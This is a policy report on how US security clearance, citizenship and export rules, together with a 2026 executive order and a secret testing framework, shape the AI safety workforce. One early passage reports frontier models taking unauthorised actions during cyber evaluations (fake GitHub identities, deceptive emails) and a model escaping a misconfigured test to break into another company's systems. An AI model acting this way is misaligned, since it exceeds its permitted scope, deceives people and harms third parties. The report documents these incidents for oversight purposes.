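# Security clearance requirements and their effects on the AI safety workforce

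## What a security clearance is and where AI oversight now needs one

A security clearance is an official finding that a government may trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Information is classified when the government formally restricts it because its disclosure could harm national security. In the United States, most people with clearances work for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or the companies that supply them. Until recently, people who study and reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rarely needed a clearance. They mostly tested commercial products and published much of what they found.

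On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires a security clearance for the part of the government's assessment of the most capable AI models that measures how well they can hack. How far the change reaches depends partly on clearance rules much older than AI and partly on a policy document that the White House has refused to publish.

### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

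Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, an authorised official marks information Confidential if its disclosure would probably damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A clearance is named after the highest level of information its holder may handle, so a person with a Top Secret clearance may also handle Secret and Confidential material.

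A clearance alone does not give access to some information. Intelligence agencies keep material about their sources and methods in compartments, labeled Sensitive Compartmented Information, and admit people to one compartment at a time. Each person admitted signs an additional agreement and reads the material only in government-approved rooms. The military's "special access programs" work in much the same way. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and now also decides which AI models the new order covers, does much of its work in compartments. Order 14409 gives no classification level for the hacking tests. If the NSA built them from its own techniques, an ordinary Top Secret clearance might not be enough to see them.

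The Energy Department, which designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has its own clearances, called L and Q, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category for information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this category, called Restricted Data. An L clearance gives access to Confidential Restricted Data and to ordinary classified information up to Secret. A Q clearance also gives access to Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data, and requires an investigation comparable to the one for Top Secret. The department interprets the 1954 Act to mean that Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A tester who wants to know whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct will therefore probably need a Q clearance.

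Even a person with the right clearance may see only the classified information their task requires, a rule called need-to-know. The 2009 order defines that task narrowly, as a lawful and authorised function of government. Scientific curiosity and a wish to check someone else's work do not qualify. A professor who kept a Top Secret clearance from an old advisory post could not ask the NSA for its AI tests to judge their quality unless an agency had requested that review.

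People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. They need a sponsor, which must be either a federal agency or a company that the government has already approved to do classified work (through a "facility clearance"). The sponsor must show that the person's job will require access. Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, agencies may request eligibility only where there is a demonstrated, foreseeable need. With rare exceptions, the applicant must also be a US citizen. Access ends when the job does, though a new sponsor can often revive a recent clearance without starting again.

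The sponsorship rule is meant to limit the number of people with access, and it does. It is also awkward for AI safety, because a researcher cannot get cleared first and look for classified work afterwards, and a small testing organisation with no government contract has nobody to sponsor its staff, however expert they are.

### The AI safety workforce

The people who study, test and reduce the risks of advanced AI fall into roughly four groups. Teams at developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train models to refuse dangerous requests and test them before release. Government testers include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the security company Irregular, also test models, usually with the developer's permission. Academics and researchers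 at non-profit groups work on methods, theory and policy.

Nearly all of this work can be done without classified information. Researchers don't need it to study a model's internal workings, check whether the model deceives its users, search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, or design ways of supervising it. Much of the testing for hacking ability is open too. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the British institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions by two AI models against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July. Both models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable at the time. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute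 published the count and admitted that it did not fully understand the behaviour. So a government body does publish at least some of what it learns about frontier models in cyber tests, and does so within weeks.

Independent evaluators already do sensitive work of this kind for companies. Nolan also relayed a report that Irregular had misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, after which the model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. The security failure was serious, even though the test had no reported classified component. Demand for outside checks may well grow. In September 2026, six developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

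Testers need classified information to answer some questions about AI models. One is whether a model can do something that a foreign intelligence service cannot already do, since the answer depends on what the NSA knows about that service. Another is whether a model has rediscovered a hacking technique that the US government keeps secret. It is hard to see how public research could substitute for classified information in these cases.

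### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three cabinet members 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models and a voluntary framework for dealing with their developers. The three were the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency.

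Officials develop a benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides which models have crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Department of War officials. The Commerce Department has a consulting role in designing the process, through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but no named part in the designation. Yet Commerce had the longer record of testing models, since Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily offered it theirs since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed this out in arguing that no new authority was necessary.

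The order describes the benchmarking process as "classified". Its wording is a little less clear about whether the threshold is also secret, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is. The order does not define the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the missing definition among the details that Congress might want to examine, along with the resources and division of labour for building the benchmark.

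There is a decent case for the secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* observes that a detailed public benchmark of offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the tests and the threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. The drawback, according to the same article, is that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what result counted as a pass, or how models compare. The secrecy is a bigger problem for outside researchers, because part of their job is finding errors in benchmarks, and they would need the test items to do that.

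The order does provide for officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". That wording leaves the choice entirely to the government, and a closing clause rules out any enforceable right to anything in the order. If the NSA wants to tell a company why its model scored as it did, and the explanation is classified, the agency can give it only to someone with a clearance and a need to know, in an approved place. Otherwise the agency has to write an unclassified version, which may leave out the detail that the company's engineers could use.

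The framework for developers has three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than its public release. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

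The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks what they can reach. Read literally, these requirements apply to the government's access, so they would protect the developer from careless or disloyal officials at least as much as they would burden the developer's own staff. But the order leaves the details of the requirements to be set in the framework.

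The order does not require anyone at an AI company to hold a security clearance. Its text never mentions clearances, participation is voluntary, and section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. A lab could hand over its model, wait 30 days and release it without employing anyone who holds a clearance, but it would be unable to see the classified tests or discuss the classified results. One critic in the online discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* called the secrecy egregious, partly because most lab staff have no clearance. That claim about staff is one person's assertion, but it is plausible for companies that mostly grew up selling software to businesses and the public.

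The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so tests for biological weapons knowledge, deception or resistance to human control are unchanged. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, towards AI security, in the sense of defending against threats such as cyberattacks. Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to work with industry on protecting AI technology. It too has a secret part, a classified annex that was due within 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

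### The framework that nobody outside has read

The White House met its deadline for the framework. On Monday 3 August an official told Axios that the framework was complete and that talks with industry about the next steps had begun. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August officials went through the document with companies at staff-level meetings in the White House. Nolan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation learned nothing of the contents and that the administration had no plan to publish the framework.

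It is unclear how much even the favoured companies knew beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. The most likely way to reconcile the accounts is that three of them had seen a draft but none had seen the final text. Attendees could not take the document home, and officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have since worked largely from memory, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September.

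The public knows about the document's contents only from people who were briefed on it. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the document defines a covered model as a closed-source one (a model whose developer keeps the underlying files to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This excludes models that anyone can download. The document does not define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks." The second term could easily cover more than the cyber capabilities named in the order, so the classified process may reach further than its legal basis suggests.

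Under one reported provision, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, which would be a real change because companies use their unreleased models heavily in-house. If that is right, the framework would restrict people who neither have nor need a clearance, using a test that outsiders cannot inspect. The leaked description does not make clear whether this is an ordinary cybersecurity control or the beginning of personnel vetting.

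The secrecy drew several objections. According to Campus Technology, five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August whether independent experts would take part in the process, and requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A coalition from left and right called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

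The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, but nearly everything of substance in them was blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). As of 13 October, the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether it let companies share models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

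Then on 30 October the government refused to release information on the framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviewed the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another 28 are communications telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest of these dates from 25 June, so officials were already deciding who got early access five weeks before the framework was final.

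The government's grounds for withholding the document affect whether someone needs a clearance to read it. In August the White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified, which implies that the document was unclassified and the administration preferred to keep it quiet. In October the government withheld the same document partly under FOIA's Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information. The official may have spoken loosely, or the government may have classified all or part of the text afterwards, which the 2009 order allows even after a request has arrived, under stricter conditions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemption claim as of 6 November. If the claim holds, a lab employee without a clearance may no longer be entitled to read rules that colleagues heard explained in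 August.

### Classified, confidential and export-controlled

People debating secret AI testing often conflate three kinds of restriction that differ in who imposes them, why, and which parts of the workforce they exclude.

| | Classified information | Company confidentiality | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | A government official with classification authority | The company, by contract and trade-secret law | Mainly the Commerce Department, under export regulations |
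| Who gets in | People with a clearance and a need-to-know | Anyone the company chooses | US citizens, permanent residents and some refugees; others where the rules or a licence allow |
| AI example | The NSA's benchmark of hacking ability | An unreleased model | Advanced chip technology |

An unreleased model is normally confidential but not classified. Under the 2009 order, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or had produced for it, so a private company's model does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. The NSA's report on that model, however, can be classified in full. An independent evaluator who tests the model under a nondisclosure agreement needs the company's permission but not a clearance. The same evaluator needs a clearance to compare results with the NSA's, and the company cannot waive that requirement.

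Export control depends on nationality and immigration status. Under its most relevant rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". Permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule, but as non-citizens they cannot ordinarily get a clearance. A green-card holder at an AI lab can therefore work freely on export-controlled technology but may be unable to read a Secret document about it. How far export law covers AI models is disputed. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden-era rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The question became pressing in June 2026, when the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan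 Center (2026) called chaotic. The ban did not involve clearances, since Fable 5 was a commercial product on public sale.

More than one of these restrictions can apply to the same document. The government withheld its 28 communications with the labs about trusted partners both as national security information and as confidential commercial information, because, as Bot Mutiny reports, the partners' names come from the companies' own customer lists. (The index calls these partners "cleared" for early access, meaning that someone approved them, not that their staff hold security clearances.) When a lab employee declines to discuss the review process, an outsider often cannot tell whether the reason is a secrecy law, an employment contract or caution.

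## Which AI researchers the citizenship rule excludes

Citizenship is the one clearance requirement that can rule people out before anyone looks at their record. With narrow exceptions, Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, limits eligibility for access to classified information to employees who are US citizens and whose history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States". "Employees" includes consultants, contractors, subcontractors and grant holders as well as officials, so an engineer on a classified contract at an AI company faces the same requirement as an NSA analyst.

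Companies that do classified work also follow the industrial security regulation, 32 CFR part 117. They must ask applicants for original or certified proof of citizenship and make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that might need classified access.

The rule also excludes permanent residents. A Canadian who has held a green card for 25 years is as ineligible as a foreign student who arrived last month. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, states in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that non-citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance". Permanent residents may enlist in the armed forces, as the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Nationals in the U.S. Armed Forces* (2026) explains, but they cannot hold the clearance that some jobs in their own unit require.

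The rule depends on present citizenship, not birthplace. Under the industrial regulation, a naturalisation certificate counts the same as a birth certificate, and the 1995 order states that the government does not discriminate by national origin in granting access. A sponsor can therefore put a naturalised citizen forward, though foreign relatives can complicate the case later.

### Limited Access Authorizations

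Non-citizens can sometimes see a small amount of classified material under a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The industrial regulation allows LAAs only in "rare circumstances", when a specific government contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. Under the 1995 order, investigators must also be able to cover the previous ten years of the person's life, and the person may see nothing above the level that the United States would release to their country of citizenship.

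The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does not count a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) as a clearance. An LAA allows access no higher than Secret, covers a single programme or project, and ends when the project does. If the holder sees classified information outside that scope, DCSA treats it as a compromise.

Non-citizens can get access to Secret information at most, and even that takes a lot of paperwork. The employer first needs an official's written decision that the information may be disclosed, or an export licence approved by the State Department. The official in charge of the contract must endorse the request, and the company must have an approved plan for controlling what the person can access. The applicant then goes through a Tier 5 investigation, the kind required for Top Secret. Unlike many citizens, non-citizens cannot start work on temporary access while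 their investigation runs.

The bigger problem for AI testing is that an LAA never covers Top Secret material, Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, intelligence information, or information about how the government secures its communications. If the NSA built its hacking benchmark from its own techniques, the benchmark would probably fall into at least one of these categories. Checking a model's answers about nuclear weapons design would involve Restricted Data.

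An LAA also requires a specific contract, which is another obstacle. Joining the voluntary framework for developers under the June 2026 order does not make a developer a government contractor. A lab that already does classified work for the Pentagon could request an LAA for that work, but a lab with no classified contract seems to have no basis for requesting an LAA.

Nationality also matters, because a foreign researcher could see at most what the United States would release to their home country. A British researcher could in principle see material that the United States shares with Britain, while a Chinese citizen could see almost nothing. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that US arms-export rules also carry a policy of denying export licences for Chinese nationals.

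No total of Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) seems to have been published, although the Pentagon should be able to produce one. In *Guidance for Employing Foreign Citizen Scientists and Engineers at Department of Defense*, a study for the White House science office, Balakrishnan, Howieson and Lee (2013) described a yearly report on every LAA in effect, with the holder's name, citizenship, duties and the reasons for granting access. The Department of Defense's current request form, *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021), also collects information for tracking requests.

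The best available evidence on how rare Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) are is old and limited. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the Naval Research Laboratory had hired 17 non-citizens in about ten years, including astrophysicists and an oceanographer whose skills it could not find in a citizen. None of them had an LAA, but the laboratory had never tried to get one, so the finding does not show how often requests are refused. The study gives a duration for only one LAA, which took about 18 months, probably because of the background investigation, and few AI models stay at the frontier for that long.

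Even for unclassified work, the laboratory had to put non-citizens through a security review, which delayed their start. One of these reviews took five years.

### Where US-based AI researchers come from

*Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classified 70 percent of 217 leading US-affiliated AI researchers as foreign-born or foreign-educated, which is the most commonly cited figure on this subject. The centre's staff chose the 217 by merging three lists of the top 100 researchers between 2010 and 2021, ranked by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index (a measure that combines the two). They searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for each person's background. Fifty of the researchers came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

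The foreign-educated group could include anyone who attended high school or earned a degree abroad, so an American with an Oxford doctorate might count. The centre did not record citizenship or make any claim about anyone's immigration status. It also left ambiguous cases out of the group, which would lower the foreign-educated share.

Just Security dates the 70 percent figure to July 2023, but the underlying data describe careers as of September 2022. The publications end in 2021, before the current generation of AI companies did most of its hiring. About three quarters of the 217 researchers worked mainly at universities while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired, so the group is probably rather different from a safety team at a frontier lab.

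The other common source is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It used papers accepted at the December 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to sample roughly the top fifth of AI researchers, and assigned each researcher to the country where they earned their undergraduate degree. By that measure, China produced 47 percent of these researchers worldwide, up from 29 percent in 2019.

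The worldwide share has little to do with US clearances, because many of those researchers work in China. Among top-tier researchers at US institutions, those with American or Chinese first degrees together made up 75 percent, up from 58 percent in 2019. The Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest* gives the same two numbers. A secondary summary, the EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, splits the 75 percent into 37 percent American and 38 percent Chinese. If the split is right, about 63 percent of top-tier researchers at US institutions took their first degree abroad. The summary calls these groups "US-born" and "Chinese-born", but MacroPolo did not measure birthplace.

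Secondary accounts of MacroPolo's work disagree, apparently because of a web page billed as version 3.0 of the tracker. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* reports that 38 percent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 had studied in China as undergraduates, and that 72 percent of the China-educated researchers now work in the United States. Just Security repeats both numbers.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. A fall from 47 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2024 would be a large reversal, yet the page presents 38 percent as the latest point in a steady rise and doesn't mention the 47 percent figure. It lists no authors. It also reports only 4,622 researchers for three conferences that together accepted more than 9,000 papers, although most AI papers have several authors. The 38 percent matches the Chinese share at US institutions in the EA Crux Project's summary, so someone may have confused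 the two, but this is a guess. MacroPolo's December 2022 data are safer to use, though older.

*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers hold undergraduate degrees from outside the United States. Kraus does not limit that group to people who work in the country, so the figure cannot be used as the foreign share of the US workforce.

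A broader measure is consistent with the 70 percent figure. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) put the foreign-born share of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates at approximately 58 percent. It also cites an estimate that half of the scientists and engineers with advanced degrees in the defence industry are foreign-born, compared with 34 percent of those elsewhere. Defence companies do plenty of unclassified work, so this estimate doesn't measure how many people with clearances are foreign-born. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that foreign birth keeps people out of defence research.

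None of these counts covers AI safety researchers separately. Just Security reports that company-level figures are not public, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs have recruited heavily among foreign-born and foreign-educated people.

### How many of them are citizens

These shares all overstate how many people the rule excludes, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) notes that scientists of Chinese origin, "many now US citizens", work throughout American universities, federal laboratories and companies. Some people born abroad were citizens from birth because their parents were American. The overstatement is probably largest for the 217 researchers behind the 70 percent figure, since people near the end of a long US career have had decades to naturalise.

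Most newer arrivals seem to want to stay. Simon cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of Chinese nationals who earned US science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the country in 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports a survey finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. However, the survey question did not separate residency from citizenship, and permanent residency alone does not make someone eligible for a clearance.

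How soon foreign researchers can become citizens depends heavily on where they were born. Naturalisation normally requires five years as a permanent resident, or three for someone married to a citizen. Researchers must first get permanent residency, and the law caps the number of green cards for each country every year. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated that the whole path took from five years to more than twelve, and could take more than twenty years from degree to citizenship for Indian and Chinese graduates in the usual green card category for people with advanced degrees. On those estimates, an Indian researcher who finished a doctorate in 2018 might not be eligible for a clearance until the late 2030s.

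Those waits are as of 2012, when the separate category for people of "extraordinary ability" had no queue for any country, so a top researcher could get through the process much faster than a capable colleague. The country limits are still in place. Kraus notes that under the Trump administration's proposed "Gold Card", Indian and Chinese applicants who paid $1 million for faster approval might still wait years.

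The rule excludes a high share of new graduates. Kraus reports that non-citizens earn the majority of US doctorates in AI-related fields. Unlike the figures on birthplace and education, this one counts citizenship, but it covers people at the career stage when the fewest have naturalised. The rule therefore affects young researchers most, especially Indian and Chinese nationals. AI safety is a young field with many early-career researchers, so its excluded share could well be higher than that of AI research as a whole.

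### A worked example: a team of 100

Suppose a lab has a safety team of 100 people. Let *f* be the share born abroad and *n* the share of those who have since become US citizens. If everyone born in the United States is a citizen, the number whom a sponsor could put forward for a clearance is

100 × (1 − *f* × (1 − *n*)).

For example, if 70 percent were born abroad and half of those have naturalised, 35 of every 100 people are not citizens and 65 are eligible. The table shows the results for other values. The inputs are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, not estimates for any real company.

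| Assumed share born abroad | None naturalised | 20% naturalised | 50% naturalised | 80% naturalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 76 | 85 | 94 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| 70% | 30 | 44 | 65 | 86 |

The citizenship rule almost certainly excludes less than 70 percent of a team that is 70 percent foreign-born, because the bottom left cell, which gives that figure, assumes that nobody has naturalised. Across the bottom row, the number of people eligible rises from 30 to 86, with each extra ten percentage points of naturalisation adding seven. For a fairly young team, a foreign-born share of 50 to 70 percent and a naturalisation rate of 20 to 50 percent seem like reasonable guesses, which would leave between 44 and 75 people eligible. Knowing where the team's members were born would narrow that range by a third to a half, to between 60 and 75 if 50 percent were born abroad, or between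 44 and 65 if 70 percent were. A lab could find the exact number for its own staff by checking their citizenship.

Few members of a 100-person team would ever need to see classified test results, but specialised work often depends on a handful of people, so a lab may lack the right people even if 65 of the 100 are eligible. Suppose five members built the team's hacking evaluations, and their citizenship is a random draw from the whole team. The chance that all five are eligible is only about 11 percent if 65 of the 100 are eligible, and about 46 percent if 86 are. In either case, the lab would more likely than not have to leave at least one of the five out of the classified discussion or send someone who knows the work less well.

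Eligibility is also only the first hurdle, so the number who end up with access will be smaller.

### The reasons for the rule

The 1995 order requires clearance holders to be free from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Its ten-year condition on LAAs suggests a further concern that investigators have trouble checking the years someone has spent abroad.

Coercion is the most convincing of these reasons. A government has legal power over its citizens wherever they live. It can refuse to renew their passports, call them up for military service, or prosecute them when they visit home. A non-citizen may also lose the right to stay in the United States and have to take what they know beyond the reach of American courts. The National Academies describe a related danger in open research. The benefits of foreign talent rest on the assumption that people come to do science and respect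 its norms, and that assumption fails if another state uses incentives or coercion to change their behaviour. The committee believes the risk could be serious because the people who come are the most capable.

Naturalisation reduces a foreign government's leverage over a researcher but does not end it, because the researcher's relatives may still live under that government. The citizenship rule therefore addresses only part of the risk, and investigators have to assess the rest case by case.

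Allegiance is a weaker argument for the rule. The naturalisation ceremony does not change a person's loyalties. The decision to naturalise is some evidence of commitment, and it would be reasonable to give it weight if everyone could naturalise after the same wait. But an Indian researcher in a twenty-year queue may be as committed as a British colleague who became a citizen after six years.

Life abroad is hard to check, but the difficulty depends more on where a person has lived than on their citizenship. A green-card holder who moved to Ohio at age eight has American school records, employers and neighbours, while a US citizen who has spent the past decade in Shanghai has few of these. The citizenship rule still excludes the green-card holder before any investigation and allows the citizen to be investigated.

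The record of known spies cannot show how non-citizens would have behaved with access to American secrets, because they have hardly ever had it. This limits what critics of the rule can conclude when they cite Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, US-born citizens who sold such secrets to Moscow.

The fullest case for judging people individually concerns export-controlled technology. The Just Security article cites a provision of the arms-export rules under which nationality alone does not bar someone from technical data. Employers can instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing dealings with their officials, or business and financial ties. It proposes that AI labs do the same, with deeper checks for people who could do more harm. Most employees would need little more than a check of their status and of government watch lists.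 Those who run cyber or weapons evaluations would face a deeper review, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face the most thorough one.

Other writers also object to excluding researchers by nationality. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets for the Chinese Communist Party, but prefers better cybersecurity and employee vetting to excluding the rest. Simon argues that such exclusion harms the United States by shrinking its research capacity and pushing talent elsewhere.

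These arguments concern access to AI companies and universities, and they do not carry over directly to state secrets. Simon wants tighter controls in sensitive fields. Just Security concedes that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals away from work designed to elicit weapons-related answers from a model. None of the three proposes giving non-citizens ordinary clearances. An employer who misjudges a member of staff may lose a trade secret, whereas the 1995 order is concerned with "irreparable damage to the national security and loss of human life". The order requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of security, and a fixed rule does that without adding difficult foreign cases to investigators' workload.

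The citizenship rule does more harm when no citizen can do the job instead. Citizens can fill most classified jobs, but this is much less certain in a narrow specialty such as detecting when a model deliberately does badly on a test, where the few experts may include several non-citizens. The LAA is meant for such shortages, but it excludes the Top Secret and intelligence material that these specialists would be most likely to need.

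The 1995 order allows the head of an agency to waive both the ten-year condition and the cap based on the person's home country if that would further "substantial national security interests". The NSA's director could therefore waive them for a foreign expert whom the agency wanted to consult. But the industrial regulation's own list of exclusions would still apply to the staff of AI companies.

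## Barring foreign staff from AI models: the order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a commercial AI product by nationality, and the restriction applied to some of the people who had built it. The episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of such restrictions at an AI company.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world.

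The order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

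### The letter and the deemed-export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses. Their deemed-export rule treats the release of such technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country that most recently gave that person citizenship or permanent residency. In the bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian who becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if they keep their Indian passport.

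An employer normally needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to export that technology to the employee's country. A chip company might therefore need a licence for a Chinese engineer but not for a Dutch one. The June order required a licence for every country, so Canadians faced the same restriction as Chinese citizens.

Commerce issued the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that they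 don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for applying these powers to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

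It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be odd if the bureau already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the text of the regulations. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, a model's answer should not count as a release of the model just because someone could copy the model's abilities by asking it millions of questions.

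These objections apply much more strongly to customers than to some of the staff. A customer sees only the model's answers, while an engineer who works with the weights has the technology itself. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. An order limited to employees who handle weights or source code would have had a stronger legal basis than the one Commerce issued.

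Legion, an American legal-software company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### Green-card holders

Anthropic wrote that the order applied to "any foreign national", and some press accounts said only US citizens could keep access. Taken literally, either description would exclude permanent residents.

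Lutnick's wording was narrower. He required a licence for release "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The 2018 Act's definition of that term, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, does not cover permanent residents. The Harvard essay gives the same interpretation of the letter. So the order almost certainly did not bar green-card holders in the United States from the models. The second letter, on 26 June, mentioned "foreign national employees" only to exempt them, so it can't have widened the ban.

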